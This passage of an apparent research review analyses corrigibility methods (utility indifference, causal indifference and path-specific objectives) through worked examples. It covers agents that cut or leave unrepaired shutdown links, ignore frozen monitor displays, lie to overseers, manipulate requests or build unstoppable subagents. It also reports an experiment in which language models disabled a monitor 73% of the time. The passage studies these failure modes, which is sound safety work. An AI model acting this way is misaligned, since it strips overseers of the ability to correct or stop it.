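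A person's political beliefs are one example. A system that recommends articles could earn more clicks by making its users' tastes more predictable, and its designers may have no good way to say which tastes the users ought to have. Sometimes the designers know what they want but can't reward it, as when the law forbids them to reward an agent for moving a market price. An overseer's decision about shutdown is another example, since the designers want the overseer to make it freely and can't say in advance which decision is right.

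To build a path-specific objective, the designers:

1. Draw a causal diagram and remove arrows until no path leads from the agent's action to the delicate variables.
2. Choose a default action.
3. Work out what values the delicate variables would have taken after the default action, with the same chance events. Farquhar and colleagues call these the natural values.
4. Score each possible action by the utility it would bring if the delicate variables took their natural values and everything else responded to the action.

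The score of action a is U_{a, Z_ā}, apart from a constant. Z stands for the delicate variables, and Z_ā for the values they would have had under the default action ā. When the agent acts over many steps, the calculation also assumes a policy for its future actions. The designers then have to cut both the direct arrows from actions to delicate variables and the arrows from the ordinary state of the world to those variables, because an action changes that state, which can change the delicate variables later.

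An agent with this objective acts as if it had no effect on the delicate variables, so it does not try to leave them alone and may change them by accident. *Stop buttons and causal graphs*, a forum post whose author independently reinvented causal indifference, gives a simple example in which people leave the stop button on the floor and the agent doesn't avoid stepping on it.

#### Estimating the natural values

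Nobody observes what would have happened after the default action, so the designers have to estimate it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways. Suppose that the delicate variable in the warehouse is how much the overseer trusts the agent:

| Method | How it works | In the warehouse | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Simulate the world under a trusted default policy | Simulate how trust would develop if the agent just sorted parcels normally | A good simulator of the whole system |
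| State baseline | Apply a rule for how the delicate variable usually changes | Assume that trust rises slightly each day | Knowledge of the usual trend |
| Fixed state | Freeze the variable at its current value | Assume that trust stays at today's level | A variable that changes little |

Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled and treat the other two as approximations. In every case, the estimate must not depend on anything the agent's current action affects, or the agent regains its motive to influence the delicate variable.

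The choice of default also matters. A comment on *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a forum post about a similar method, describes an agent whose default is to act at random. People might never bother to shut down such an agent. The real agent would then be confident that nobody was going to press the button, and it wouldn't put any effort into checking.

#### Why experiments are not enough

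Even unlimited experiments generally can't measure a path-specific effect that lasts more than one time step. Suppose the agent rearranges the warehouse shelves. The new layout affects tomorrow's output both directly and by changing the overseer's trust. To score the layout, we need to know what the output would be if the shelves were in their new places but the overseer's trust were what it would have been with the old layout. We can't observe that output, because on any real day the overseer reacts to the shelves that are actually there.

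Farquhar and colleagues rely here on a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl. Estimation is a problem when the action affects a variable that then affects the outcome along two routes, one that the objective keeps and one that it removes. The shelf layout is such a variable. A simulator can avoid this problem by replaying the same chance events with a different action, but that requires further assumptions about how the world works. A poor estimate may lead the agent to make worse decisions, but the agent still has no motive to influence the delicate variable, because its model contains no path from its action to that variable.

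Causal indifference is easier to estimate because do(press) and do(no press) are ordinary interventions. Designers could in principle measure both terms by forcing or blocking requests at random, as Taylor's die does, and recording what each policy achieves.

### Which arrows causal indifference removes

Imposing a value on the request removes the first arrow of the shutdown chain:

first action (D₁)   request (H) → second action (D₂) → shutdown (S) → utility (U)

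The causal diagram now has no path from the first action through the request to utility. Everitt and colleagues' result on such diagrams therefore implies that, if the rule for the second action is taken as given, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the request when it chooses its first action.

The agent still counts the effects of its first action, D₁, that don't pass through H. If it builds forklifts that ignore shutdown orders, D₁ affects S directly. The forklifts keep running under do(H=0), which lowers U_S.

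However, do(H=h) cuts H off from all its causes, including the conveyor, the display and the overseer's own judgement, as well as the agent's action. A path-specific objective that uses natural values doesn't have to do this. Suppose that the overseer presses the button exactly when the conveyor jams, and that the agent has no effect on jams. The overseer would have made the same choice after the default action, so the natural value of the request is "press" on days with a jam and "no press" on other days. The agent ignores its own influence on the overseer but still accounts for the connection between jams and requests.

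Causal indifference replaces these natural values with a fixed distribution over requests that is the same every day. In their comparison of the methods, Carey and Everitt call this distribution non-degenerate, meaning that it gives some weight to both a request and no request. The agent therefore ignores both its own influence on the request and every reason the overseer might have for making one.

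### Two changes, not one

In the coin example, causal indifference removes the gain from building the arm. Heads keeps its 50% chance under do(no press), so watching and building the arm are both worth 5 in task utility. On tails the arm would still press the button, but the intervention overrides it. If building the arm lowers utility even slightly, the agent won't build it. The agent also has no reason to remove an arm that someone else has set to press on heads.

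This result comes from replacing conditioning with intervention and doesn't depend on giving shutdown any weight. Giving shutdown some weight makes the agent prepare for it, even if the agent still conditions. Causal indifference makes both changes at once, so people often treat them as one.

The table below separates them. It is derived from the definitions, and none of the papers presents it this way. It reuses the coin and heavy machinery examples from the discussion of utility indifference, with the same utilities, and gives shutting down in the coin example a utility of 4. "Positive weight" means half the weight on each case.

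| | No weight on shutdown | Positive weight on shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditioning** | Builds the arm (10 against 5) and unstoppable machines (100 against 99) | Builds the arm (7 against 4.5) but makes the machines stoppable (49.5 against −450) |
| **Intervening** | Gains nothing from the arm (5 each) but builds unstoppable machines (100 against 99) | Gains nothing from the arm (4.5 each) and makes the machines stoppable (49.5 against −450) |

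Soares and colleagues' version of utility indifference belongs in the top left and causal indifference in the bottom right. Carey and Everitt's algorithm for utility indifference conditions on H=1, as the original does, but their diagram shows both methods as imposing a value on the request. It shows utility indifference as always imposing "no request", which would put it in the bottom left.

Several early proposals ended up in the top right. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* gave fixed weights to "press" and "no press" but still conditioned on them. Three years later, a commenter pointed out that the agent could enter a lottery and arrange for a press whenever it lost, so that nearly all of the cases without a press would be wins.

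A comment on another forum post, *Double indifference is better indifference*, gives an example in which the agent can switch its own goal from making paperclips to making staples. The agent first learns how many resources it has, with a one-in-ten chance of having the maximum of 10. Its best policy is to press the switch exactly when it has 10. The staples goal then applies only in the luckiest case, so the agent plans as if that case came up half the time. The only fix the commenter knew of was to set the switch by intervention. In the discussion under *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, Taylor replied that the causal version of indifference doesn't have this problem.

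*Stop buttons and causal graphs* illustrates the bottom row with an AI that fills a cauldron. Its stop button won't work until somebody fixes a circuit breaker. If the designers delete the button's causes from the AI's model and set the button to "not pressed", the AI sees repairing the breaker as a waste of time. If they instead set the button to a 50% chance of "pressed", the AI will make a small sacrifice to repair the breaker.

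The weight q determines how much task utility an agent will give up for shutdown utility. The agent gives up an amount x of task utility to avoid a loss y of shutdown utility whenever q × x is less than (1 − q) × y. In the machinery example, x is 1 and y is 1,000, so the agent builds stoppable machines as long as q is below about 0.999. Soares and colleagues had asked how much an agent should give up to stay stoppable. With causal indifference, the designers can answer by choosing q, but they still need some other way to decide which value is right. If building stoppable machines reduced task utility by 2,000, an agent with equal weights would build the unstoppable ones. One reader who discussed the 2015 paper worried about this kind of case, because the decisions with the most task utility at stake may also be the most dangerous.

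### The price: losing bets

Taylor identified two problems with the die. One concerns what the agent does about backup means of shutdown. The other is that the agent makes bad bets because it acts as if the button's position were unrelated to anyone's intention to press it.

An ordinary purchase can be such a bet. The warehouse overseer presses the button whenever the conveyor jams, which happens on half of all days. Buying a spare belt lowers task utility by 1 unit, but the belt prevents a loss of 4 units if the conveyor jams while the agent is working. Under do(no press), the conveyor jams half the time and the agent keeps working, so it expects to gain 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1 unit and buys the belt. In reality, the overseer stops the agent after every jam, so it never gets to fit the belt.

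Other people can exploit the same mistake. Someone could charge the agent 1 unit a day for a promise to pay 3 units if the conveyor jams and nobody presses the button. The agent expects to gain 0.5 units a day, but the promise never pays out.

Readers who discussed the 2015 paper found a similar trick, which depends on where in the causal chain the intervention happens. Suppose the agent knows that people are going to press the button, and someone offers it 2 units for 1 if there is no press. If "no press" means that nobody physically pushes the button, an agent that intervenes only on the button's electronic reading can turn the offer down, because in the case it imagines, people still push the button and only the reading is different. But if the offer depends on the reading itself, the agent accepts. An outsider can therefore influence it by promising large rewards in a situation that won't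 arise.

#### Can an indifferent agent bet sensibly?

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* uses a betting example to show that some of this drawback is inherent in indifference. An agent sends a courier to Northland or Southland and bets on which will win a contest. The winner stands in for the shutdown request. The agent's choice of destination affects who wins, because whichever side receives the courier has only a 10% chance of winning.

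| Courier and bet | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected utility | Value with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To Northland, bet on Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10% | 0.1 | **0.5** |
| To Northland, bet on Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | **0.8** | 0.4 |
| To Southland, bet on Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 | **0.5** |
| To Southland, bet on Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | **0.8** | 0.4 |

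The post's weak indifference condition requires the agent to prefer one action to another if the first is better whoever wins. The agent must therefore prefer the first row to the fourth, since 1.0 is greater than 0.9 and 0.0 is greater than −0.1. For the same reason, it must prefer the third row to the second.

The post's other condition, "sane pure bets", is about choices that differ only in the bet. Sending the courier to Northland gives Northland a 10% chance whichever way the agent bets, so a sensible agent bets on Southland and prefers the second row to the first. By the same reasoning, it prefers the fourth row to the third. Under both conditions, then, the agent prefers the first row to the fourth, the fourth to the third, the third to the second, and the second to the first. No consistent ranking can contain this cycle, so no agent can meet both conditions.

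Causal indifference with equal weights meets the indifference condition, but the agent picks the first or third row, each with an actual expected utility of 0.1, when 0.8 was available.

A commenter on the post proposed a method much like causal indifference, called "causal utility mixing". The designers would set the weights according to how worried they were at the start about needing to shut the agent down. The commenter acknowledged that such an agent must be irrational in some way.

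#### Is the cost acceptable?

In a later online discussion of a design with two negotiating subagents, the designer accepted that the agent would lose money to anyone who understood that the button and people's intentions are correlated. The designer didn't think this was necessarily fatal, because a corrigible agent will probably be inefficient in some way. A critic suspected that a real solution shouldn't make the agent less capable, which would rule out acting on false beliefs. The critic's view fits the fifth desideratum, that the agent should otherwise maximise U_N, and Soares and colleagues made the same complaint about the bad gambles in Armstrong's version. The courier example supports the designer, because it shows that any indifferent agent must sometimes bet badly.

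Commenters on *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* also dispute whether ignoring the signs of a coming press is a fault. In the example, somebody tosses a fair coin, and the agent sees the result and makes either a paperclip or a staple. Somebody then presses the button if the coin landed heads. Paperclips have value only if there is a press, and staples only if there isn't.

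If a useful paperclip is worth 3 and a useful staple is worth 2, an agent that followed the coin would make a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails, averaging 2.5. Taylor's agent treats the coin as irrelevant to the button, so it always makes a paperclip and averages 1.5.

One commenter thought this was just what the designers had asked for, since the coin matters only because of its effect on the button, and the agent is supposed to ignore effects that work through the button. The person who raised the example replied that it shows a further requirement is needed. Ideally, an agent that saw people getting ready to shut it down would conclude that its goal was probably wrong and begin a safe shutdown early to avoid doing more damage, without trying to influence their decision. The agent in *Stop buttons and causal graphs* instead ignores a hand moving towards the button and switches off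 only when it sees the button go down. The post's author later marked the design as obsolete because it makes the wrong side bets.

The objection is right that an agent can ignore its influence on a request without ignoring what causes the request. The agent can't affect the coin, so under a path-specific objective with natural values, the press would still follow the coin and the agent would make the right object each time. The spare belt and the promise about jams would stop being attractive for the same reason. But the designers would need to know how the overseer would have reacted to the default action under the same circumstances, which they generally can't learn from experiments. A commenter also reports that Taylor knew of a version that reacts to signs that a press is coming, but that it isn't reflectively consistent, meaning the agent would prefer to switch to a different decision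 rule.

Natural values don't help with the courier, because the agent's own action changes the odds. If the default is to send the courier to Southland, the agent assumes that Northland has a 90% chance of winning no matter where the agent sends the courier. It then sends the courier to Northland, bets on Northland, and loses the bet nine times out of ten.

How much the method harms the agent's performance depends on the overseer. If requests follow a fixed inspection schedule, they have little to do with events in the warehouse, so the agent loses little by ignoring any connection. A shutdown button is meant for an overseer who watches closely and presses it exactly when something goes wrong. With that kind of overseer, the agent's planning assumption is badly wrong and its performance suffers most.

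## Will an agent that ignores its effects on overseers preserve, repair or warn about the shutdown mechanism?

A causally indifferent agent will maintain the machinery that carries out a shutdown request, but not the machinery that helps the overseer decide whether to make one. A utility-indifferent agent won't give up any task utility to maintain either. If designers make an agent ignore all the effects it has through overseers, it stops giving warnings. If they also leave out the shutdown utility, the agent may disable a working shutdown mechanism.

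The papers on these methods don't put numbers on a repair. The following example applies their published definitions to invented numbers.

### A fault between the request and the stop

In the warehouse, the overseer's button sends a signal along a link to a relay that cuts the agent's power. The link has become unreliable and carries the signal only half the time. The agent can ignore the fault, repair it or tell people about it:

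- With no request, normal work has a task utility of 10.
- After a request, stopping has a shutdown utility of 0 and running on has a shutdown utility of −100.
- Repairing the link costs 1 unit of task utility and makes the link fully reliable.
- Warning people costs 0.1 units. They mend the link nine times in ten and otherwise leave it as it is.

After a warning, the agent keeps running only if people fail to repair the link (10%) and the link then drops the signal (50%), which gives a 5% chance overall.

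| First action | Task utility if no request | Chance of running on after a request | Score under utility indifference | Score under causal indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 50% | **10** | 10 − 50 = −40 |
| Warn | 9.9 | 5% | 9.9 | 9.9 − 5 = 4.9 |
| Repair | 9 | 0% | 9 | 9 − 0 = **9** |

The utility-indifferent agent does nothing. If it leaves the link alone, it expects a shutdown utility of −50 after a request, so its compensating term is 10 + 50 = 60 and its total is 10. If it repairs the link, the compensating term and the total are both 9. This applies Theorem 6 of Soares and colleagues to an old part instead of a new machine. The agent won't give a warning either, even though doing so would lower its utility by only 0.1 units.

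The causally indifferent agent repairs the link. If it can't, perhaps because the link is in a locked cabinet, it warns people. For this fault, it meets the third criterion for corrigibility, which is to repair safety measures or at least notify the programmers. The designers don't need to write a rule about repairs, because the agent plans for a shutdown request and a faulty link makes that plan go badly.

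A link can also fail by stopping the agent when nobody has asked it to stop. Suppose the relay trips on a fifth of the days when nobody requests shutdown, which reduces the agent's task utility by 2 units on average. Repairing the link still lowers utility by 1 unit, and cutting it lowers utility by 0.1. The utility-indifferent agent expects 8 units if it does nothing, 9 if it repairs the link and 9.9 if it cuts it, so it cuts the link. Under causal indifference, cutting the link scores 9.9 − 100 = −90.1, so the agent repairs it.

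The same reasoning appears in the online discussion of the design with two negotiating subagents, where a critic suggested that the agent would tamper with the signal that reports the button's position. The designer replied that the agent would change the signal only to make it more accurate. One subagent plans for the button being pressed and the other for it not being pressed, so a false reading is bad for both.

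### How much will the agent pay for upkeep?

The weight q on the case without a request sets the price of upkeep, just as it does for stoppable machines. If some upkeep costs c units of task utility and lowers the chance of running on after a request from p₀ to p₁, and running on loses L units, the agent prefers the upkeep to doing nothing when:

q × c < (1 − q) × (p₀ − p₁) × L

With equal weights, this becomes c < (p₀ − p₁) × L. The agent would give up as much as 0.5 × 100 = 50 units to repair the link, or 0.45 × 100 = 45 units to give the warning. The repair takes 0.9 units more than the warning, but it lowers the chance of running on by a further 5 percentage points, which is worth 5 units. So when both are possible, the agent repairs the link if that takes less than 5.1 units, and otherwise gives the warning.

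Some designers may not want an agent to touch its own off switch, even to fix it. They could add a penalty for repairs, and in this example any penalty that raised the total above 5.1 units would make the agent call for help instead.

The agent's choice also depends on the weight q. It repairs the link when q is below about 0.85, warns people when q is between about 0.85 and 0.998, and does nothing when q is higher. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, Taylor's post on the three-sided die, notes that a q very close to 1 gives a variant of utility indifference. In this example, "very close" means that the designers give the shutdown case less than about 1/450 of the total weight.

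#### Checking for faults

Causal indifference limits the endless rechecking that Soares and colleagues worried about, but the limit depends on the penalty for running on.

Suppose the chance that the link has the fault is only 2%, and an inspection finds 99% of faults. Without an inspection, the expected loss after a request is 2% × 50% × 100 = 1 unit. The first inspection is worth up to about 0.97 units, allowing for the units lost to any repair. A second, independent inspection is worth only about 0.01 units, so the agent soon goes back to sorting parcels.

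If the penalty for running on were a million instead of 100, the second inspection would be worth about 99 units, so the agent would give up its whole task utility of 10 to make it. A very large penalty ensures that the agent prefers any available way of obeying to any chance of disobeying, and Carey and Everitt rely on a sufficiently large one in their Proposition 17. But the same penalty also gives the agent reason to do more and more checking as faults become less likely.

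#### Building stoppable subagents

The threshold also applies to machines the agent hasn't built yet. Suppose the agent needs a forklift, and building one that stops on request takes 1 unit more than building one that doesn't. The unstoppable forklift is certain to keep running after a request to stop, so p₀ − p₁ is 1, and the agent will give up as many as 100 units to avoid building it.

This agrees with Carey and Everitt, who write that causal indifference gives an agent an incentive to avoid constructing incorrigible subagents.

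Hudson takes a stricter approach to subagents. The method assumes a known set of actions that create incorrigible agents, and it penalises them by more than the largest possible difference in value between any two actions, so no benefit from such an action can outweigh the penalty. Listing these actions is difficult. Hudson leaves a full definition to later work and suggests that, for now, designers could count any action that trains a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

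The form of the penalty can also undermine the agent's motive to build machines that can be stopped. In Carey and Everitt's propositions, the shutdown utility is a flat −k unless the agent and all its subagents have stopped. Suppose the warehouse already contains one forklift that nobody can stop. A shutdown request will then bring the full penalty whatever the agent does. Building a second unstoppable forklift scores 10 − 100 = −90, and building a stoppable one scores 9 − 100 = −91, so the agent builds the unstoppable one. A shutdown utility that scored each machine separately would restore the motive.

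Soares and colleagues point out that if an agent takes extra trouble to make a subagent corrigible, this may help convince the programmers that the agent itself is corrigible, and so make them less likely to press the button. They don't regard this as manipulation. A causally indifferent agent gains from the forklift's ability to stop but not from reassuring the overseer, so it has no reason to fake that ability to prevent a request.

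### Where does the request begin?

Whether a part is upstream or downstream of the request depends on what the designers choose as H. Suppose the button has rusted and goes down only half the time when pushed. If H is the overseer's push, the button is downstream. The agent's options score −40, 4.9 and 9, as they did for the link, so it repairs the button. If H is the position of the button, the agent plans for "up" and "down" without regard to whether anyone pushes it. The same options score 10, 9.9 and 9, so the agent doesn't repair the button.

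Taylor's die works in this second way, because it sets the button's position. The agent has a reason to maintain the wire leading from the button, because it still needs to know which position the die set, but it has no reason to make sure that a person can push the button down.

Putting H even later leaves more of the mechanism unmaintained. In the discussion of the two-subagent design, the critic considered defining H as the signal that reaches the agent. When the agent copied itself, it might leave out the part that transmits the signal, since it would expect the signal to arrive anyway, and the copy's button would then do nothing.

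Designers therefore have a reason to put H as early as they can, at the overseer's decision. The agent then has a reason to maintain everything from the overseer's finger onwards. But a hidden mechanism can't force a decision the way it can force a button, so the agent would have to use its own model of the warehouse to work out what would happen if the overseer decided to stop it. It would not maintain any part of the shutdown mechanism that was missing from that model.

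### A fault that prevents the request

Now suppose that the button, link and relay all work, but the display that shows the overseer what the agent is doing has frozen. The agent loses 1 unit if it repairs the display and 0.1 units if it warns people, who then fix the display nine times out of ten.

Under either method, doing nothing scores 10, a warning scores 9.9 and a repair scores 9, so both agents do nothing. A working display makes no difference to the causally indifferent agent. When it plans for a request, it assumes that the overseer asks for a shutdown even though the display is frozen, and when it plans for no request, it assumes that the overseer stays silent whatever the display shows.

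A larger penalty doesn't help. If the agent scored −1,000,000 for continuing to run after a shutdown request, it would be even more careful with the link but would still ignore the display.

#### The exception for utility indifference

The scores above assume that the display is unrelated to how well the task is going. If the two are related, the version of utility indifference that conditions on "no press" can give the agent a motive to repair the display, though a bad one.

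Suppose the conveyor jams on half of all days. Task utility without a press is 12 on a day with no jam and 8 on a day with one, which averages 10. While the display is frozen, any presses are unrelated to jams, so leaving it frozen scores 10. Once the display works, the overseer presses the button exactly when it shows a jam. Days without a press then have no jams, so repairing the display scores 12 minus 1 for the repair, or 11, and the agent repairs it. The agent is managing the news, as in the coin example.

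The motive reverses if the overseer tends to press on days that the agent rates highly, which is likely when the task utility is wrong. If the overseer pressed exactly on the days worth 12, a working display would leave the agent with an expected value of 8, and the agent would give up as much as 2 units to freeze the display. Causal indifference avoids both motives, as it does with the coin.

#### Informing the overseer

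Carey and Everitt write that causal indifference "does not incentivise the agent to properly inform the human". This is true of the display but not of the link, because the causally indifferent agent raises its score from −40 to 4.9 by telling people about a broken link. The agent has a reason to share information that helps people carry out a shutdown, but not information that helps them decide whether to request one.

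Their standard for the overseer's decision may not require the display either. They call an overseer vigilant if the overseer asks the agent to stop whenever stopping it has a higher expected utility than letting it continue, given what the overseer knows. Suppose the agent's work is worth 10 to the overseer on 95% of days and −100 on the other 5%, when it goes wrong. An overseer with a frozen display can't tell which days are which. Letting the agent run has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, and stopping it has a value of 0. The overseer therefore leaves it running and counts as vigilant, despite losing 100 on each bad day. A working display would let the overseer stop the agent on only those days, for an average of 9.5.

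If each bad day had a value of −300 instead, letting the agent run without a display would have an expected value of −5.5. A vigilant overseer would then have to stop the agent every day and lose the benefit of its work. This fits Carey and Everitt's remark that more information about the agent's future behaviour helps a person be vigilant with fewer requests. The third mark of corrigibility is stricter in the first case, because it requires the agent to repair the display or report the fault even though the overseer is already vigilant without it.

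Repairing the display also makes a request more likely, which is in tension with the third desideratum, that the agent should have no incentive to cause a press. A ban on seeking requests could discourage an honest report about the display as well as deliberate provocation. Thorstad drops this requirement when restating the shutdown problem, arguing that it may be good for an agent to encourage its own shutdown if its actions would lead to catastrophe. Dropping it would allow a warning about the display but wouldn't give the agent a motive to send one.

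#### Leaving a working monitor alone

An agent that ignores the display has no motive to break it unless doing so brings some other benefit, but it also has no motive to avoid breaking it if it loses nothing by doing so. Hudson notes the same weakness in a different method and recommends building the channel for corrections so that disrupting it always leaves the agent worse off. A loss of 0.1 is enough to stop an otherwise indifferent agent from breaking the display, but not an agent that would gain 0.2 by taking the display's power supply.

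Hudson also tested whether three language models (Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo) would leave a monitor alone while working on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The instructions told them that the monitor would read their reasoning and have them shut down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the instructions also mentioned a way to disable the monitor, the models used it 73% of the time on average. The rate fell to 1% when Hudson told them to pursue a modified goal that scores each action as if the agent would refuse any correction, and adds a small bonus for accepting corrections. The monitor always worked, so the experiment tested preservation, not repair.

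Farquhar and colleagues built a small game that shows how an agent behaves when it ignores its effect on a variable. The agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point, and a short path earns 10 but has a person standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective that holds the person's position fixed takes the long path.

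In another version, the agent acts at random 10% of the time and sometimes pushes the person into the river by accident. It then takes the short path, because the person is no longer in the way. The game has no rescue action, and the objective wouldn't reward one, because it would still treat the person as being in the river. An agent that treated the display in this way would keep working after breaking it by accident.

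Farquhar and colleagues warn that removing an agent's motive to influence something is enough for safety only if that thing is "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives fumbling. Stability isn't enough for the display, though, because it can freeze without any action by the agent, and somebody then has to notice.

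The same applies to the overseer. According to its designer, the two-subagent scheme, which also fixes the button's state by intervention, isn't meant to make the agent maintain the button or protect the people who operate it. The agent wouldn't particularly care if its work happened to kill them.

### Ignoring every effect that passes through overseers

Causal indifference makes an agent ignore only its effect on whether the overseer requests shutdown. The agent still considers its other effects on what people do, so it warns them about the broken link. But it values the warning because it gets the link repaired, whether or not the warning is true.

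Suppose an honest report leads people to repair the link nine times in ten, while a false claim that the link is about to catch fire leads them to repair it every time. If making either statement lowers the agent's score by 0.1 units, the honest report scores 4.9 and the lie scores 9.9. The lie also scores higher than the agent repairing the link itself, which scores 9. An agent that repairs faults in one situation may therefore deceive people in another, which violates the second mark of corrigibility.

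Designers could respond by widening the cut. They could use a path-specific objective that treats everything about overseers as delicate, including their beliefs, their requests and their work on the link. The agent would then assume that people behave as they would have done after a default action. If the default is to do nothing, nobody mends the link:

| First action | Ignoring only its influence on the request | Ignoring all influence through overseers |
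|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −40 | −40 |
| Warn honestly | 4.9 | 9.9 − 50 = −40.1 |
| Warn of a fire that isn't coming | **9.9** | 9.9 − 50 = −40.1 |
| Repair | 9 | **9** |

The wider cut removes the agent's motive to lie, but it also removes its motive to give an honest warning. The agent would lose 0.1 units by doing either, and its objective ignores any effect they would have. The agent still repairs the link if it can. If it can't, it says nothing, even though a warning would usually get the link mended for a very small loss.

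Repair remains worthwhile to the agent only if it can do the work alone. Suppose the agent has to ask the overseer for the key to the cabinet. The overseer's decision to hand over the key is also delicate, so the agent assumes that asking makes no difference. It expects the cabinet to stay locked and the link to stay faulty. Requiring the agent to get approval before working on its own off switch would have the same result.

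Changing the default to "warn people about faults" doesn't solve this. The agent now assumes that people have received a warning whatever it does, and that they mend the link nine times in ten. Doing nothing scores 10 − 5 = 5, and giving the warning scores 4.9. If the agent can't repair the link, or if a repair would use more than 5 units, it does nothing, and the people it expects to mend the link don't know about the fault.

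The two cuts therefore fail in different ways. With the narrow cut, an agent may tell people about a broken link, but it chooses whichever message best serves its goal. With the wide cut, it has no reason to mislead people to change what they do, but it also has no reason to tell them anything useful. Choosing which paths to cut isn't enough to separate honest warnings from lies, because both work by changing what people believe.

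### Leaving out the shutdown utility

Farquhar and colleagues' general method doesn't involve a shutdown utility. A designer could take an agent's ordinary task utility, label the request as delicate, and have the agent assume that requests arrive at their natural rate.

This can make the agent cut the link, although it looks like a simpler route to indifference. Suppose the overseer would naturally request a shutdown on 5% of days. The agent earns 10 units on days it runs and nothing on days it stops, and it loses 0.1 units if it cuts the link. The table compares this objective with one that always assumes "no request", again with no shutdown utility.

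| State of the link | First action | Requests at 5% | "No request" imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Leave it alone | 9.5 | **10** |
| Working | Cut it | **9.9** | 9.9 |
| Faulty half the time | Leave it alone | 9.75 | **10** |
| Faulty half the time | Repair it | 8.55 | 9 |
| Faulty half the time | Cut it | **9.9** | 9.9 |

When requests come at their natural rate, the agent cuts a working link. It treats the chance of a request as fixed at 5%, so it can't gain by changing that chance, but it can still gain by changing what happens after a request. With a working link, the agent loses 5% of its working days, which it recovers by cutting the link.

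Everitt and colleagues' result on causal diagrams predicts this. The agent has no instrumental control incentive on the request, but it can have one on the link, because a path still runs from its action through the link to the task utility. In this example, the agent expects to gain 5% × 10 = 0.5 units by cutting the link, so it has a motive to do so whenever cutting sacrifices less than that. The motive shrinks as requests become rarer. If cutting sacrifices 0.1 units, the motive disappears once requests come on fewer than 1% of days.

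The agent also behaves wrongly when the link is faulty. It prefers the faulty link to a working one because the faulty link drops half of all shutdown requests. It won't repair the fault, and it will give up 0.1 units to disable the link completely.

In the small game in Taylor's *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, the agent can make 10 paperclips and provoke a press of the shutdown button, or destroy the button and make only 9. An agent that takes the button's state as given never destroys the button, because doing so only loses it a paperclip. This doesn't show that the agent would also preserve the link between the button and shutdown. Destroying the button matters in the game only because it prevents a press, whereas if the link is cut, the overseer can still press the button but the press has no effect.

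Imposing "no request" removes the motive to cut the working link. The agent expects to work every day whether or not it cuts the link, so cutting it would lose 0.1 units and gain nothing. The agent also has no reason to repair a faulty link, and its scores for leaving the link alone or repairing it match those of the utility-indifferent agent.

Restoring the shutdown utility gives the agent a reason to maintain the shutdown mechanism, even when requests come on only 5% of days. Leaving a working link alone still scores 9.5, but cutting it now scores about 4.4, because the agent expects a penalty of 100 on one day in twenty. With a faulty link, doing nothing scores 7, a repair scores 8.55 and a warning scores about 9.2, so the agent warns people. The natural rate has the same effect here as a q of 0.95, which is in the range where a warning scores higher than a repair.

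A designer might instead try to protect the link by treating it as delicate too, so that the agent ignores its own influence on it. Without a shutdown utility, this stops the agent from cutting a working link, because the agent expects the link to keep working even if it cuts it. But the agent also expects a faulty link to stay faulty even if it repairs it. With the shutdown utility restored and equal weights on the two cases, doing nothing about the faulty link then scores −40 and repairing it scores −41.

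## What damage to oversight can an indifferent agent still do?

An indifferent agent has no motive to change whether the overseer asks it to stop, but it can still leave the overseer misled, inattentive or without a backup means of shutdown. It may manipulate the overseer because doing so serves its goals in some other way. It may block shutdown methods that its designers didn't count as requests. It may weaken the overseer's judgement as a side effect of its work.

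### Having no motive and having no effect

Suppose the warehouse agent runs forklifts because they move parcels quickly, but they are so loud that the overseer can't hear the alarm for a jammed conveyor. If the overseer had another way to hear the alarm, the agent would make the same plans and expect the same utility, so it has no instrumental control incentive on the request. The noise still prevents requests the overseer would otherwise have made.

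Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, uses "impact incentive" for an agent's tendency to influence a variable, whether the influence helps the agent gain utility or is only a side effect. An instrumental control incentive covers only influence that helps. Indifference methods remove only this narrower incentive, so the agent can still damage oversight through side effects, such as the noise of its forklifts.

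The same gap appears if we ask what the agent intends. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision, through that outcome, to its utility. If the agent's objective contains no such path through the request, the agent doesn't intend to silence the overseer under the paper's definition of intention. It could therefore pass a test for bad intentions and still leave the overseer unable to control it.

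The second mark of corrigibility forbids *attempts* to manipulate or deceive, so it depends partly on the agent's intentions. Carey and Everitt instead base their standard on the agent's actions and their results. They point out that this is easier to test, because it doesn't require access to the agent's internals.

### When manipulating the overseer pays anyway

Both indifference methods fail in Carey and Everitt's Example 25. An agent first decides whether to manipulate its overseer, and later decides whether to shut down. Half the time the overseer would be better off if the agent kept running, and half the time if it stopped.

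Without manipulation, the overseer requests shutdown exactly when stopping is better. With manipulation, the overseer has a 50% chance of making no request, regardless of the situation, and otherwise decides as usual.

The agent's task utility is 1 for running, plus a bonus γ for manipulating. The bonus is positive but can be as small as we like, and the agent gets it whether or not manipulation affects the request. The shutdown utility is 0 for stopping and −1 for running on, multiplied by a weight β. For the overseer, a running agent is worth 1 when running is better and −3 when stopping is better, and a stopped agent is worth 0.

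| Policy | Task utility with "no request" imposed | Shutdown utility with "request" imposed | Score under causal indifference | Overseer's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't manipulate, then obey | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Manipulate, then obey | 1 + γ | 0 | **1 + γ** | −1/4 |
| Manipulate, then ignore requests | 1 + γ | −1 | 1 + γ − β | −1 |
| Always shut down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

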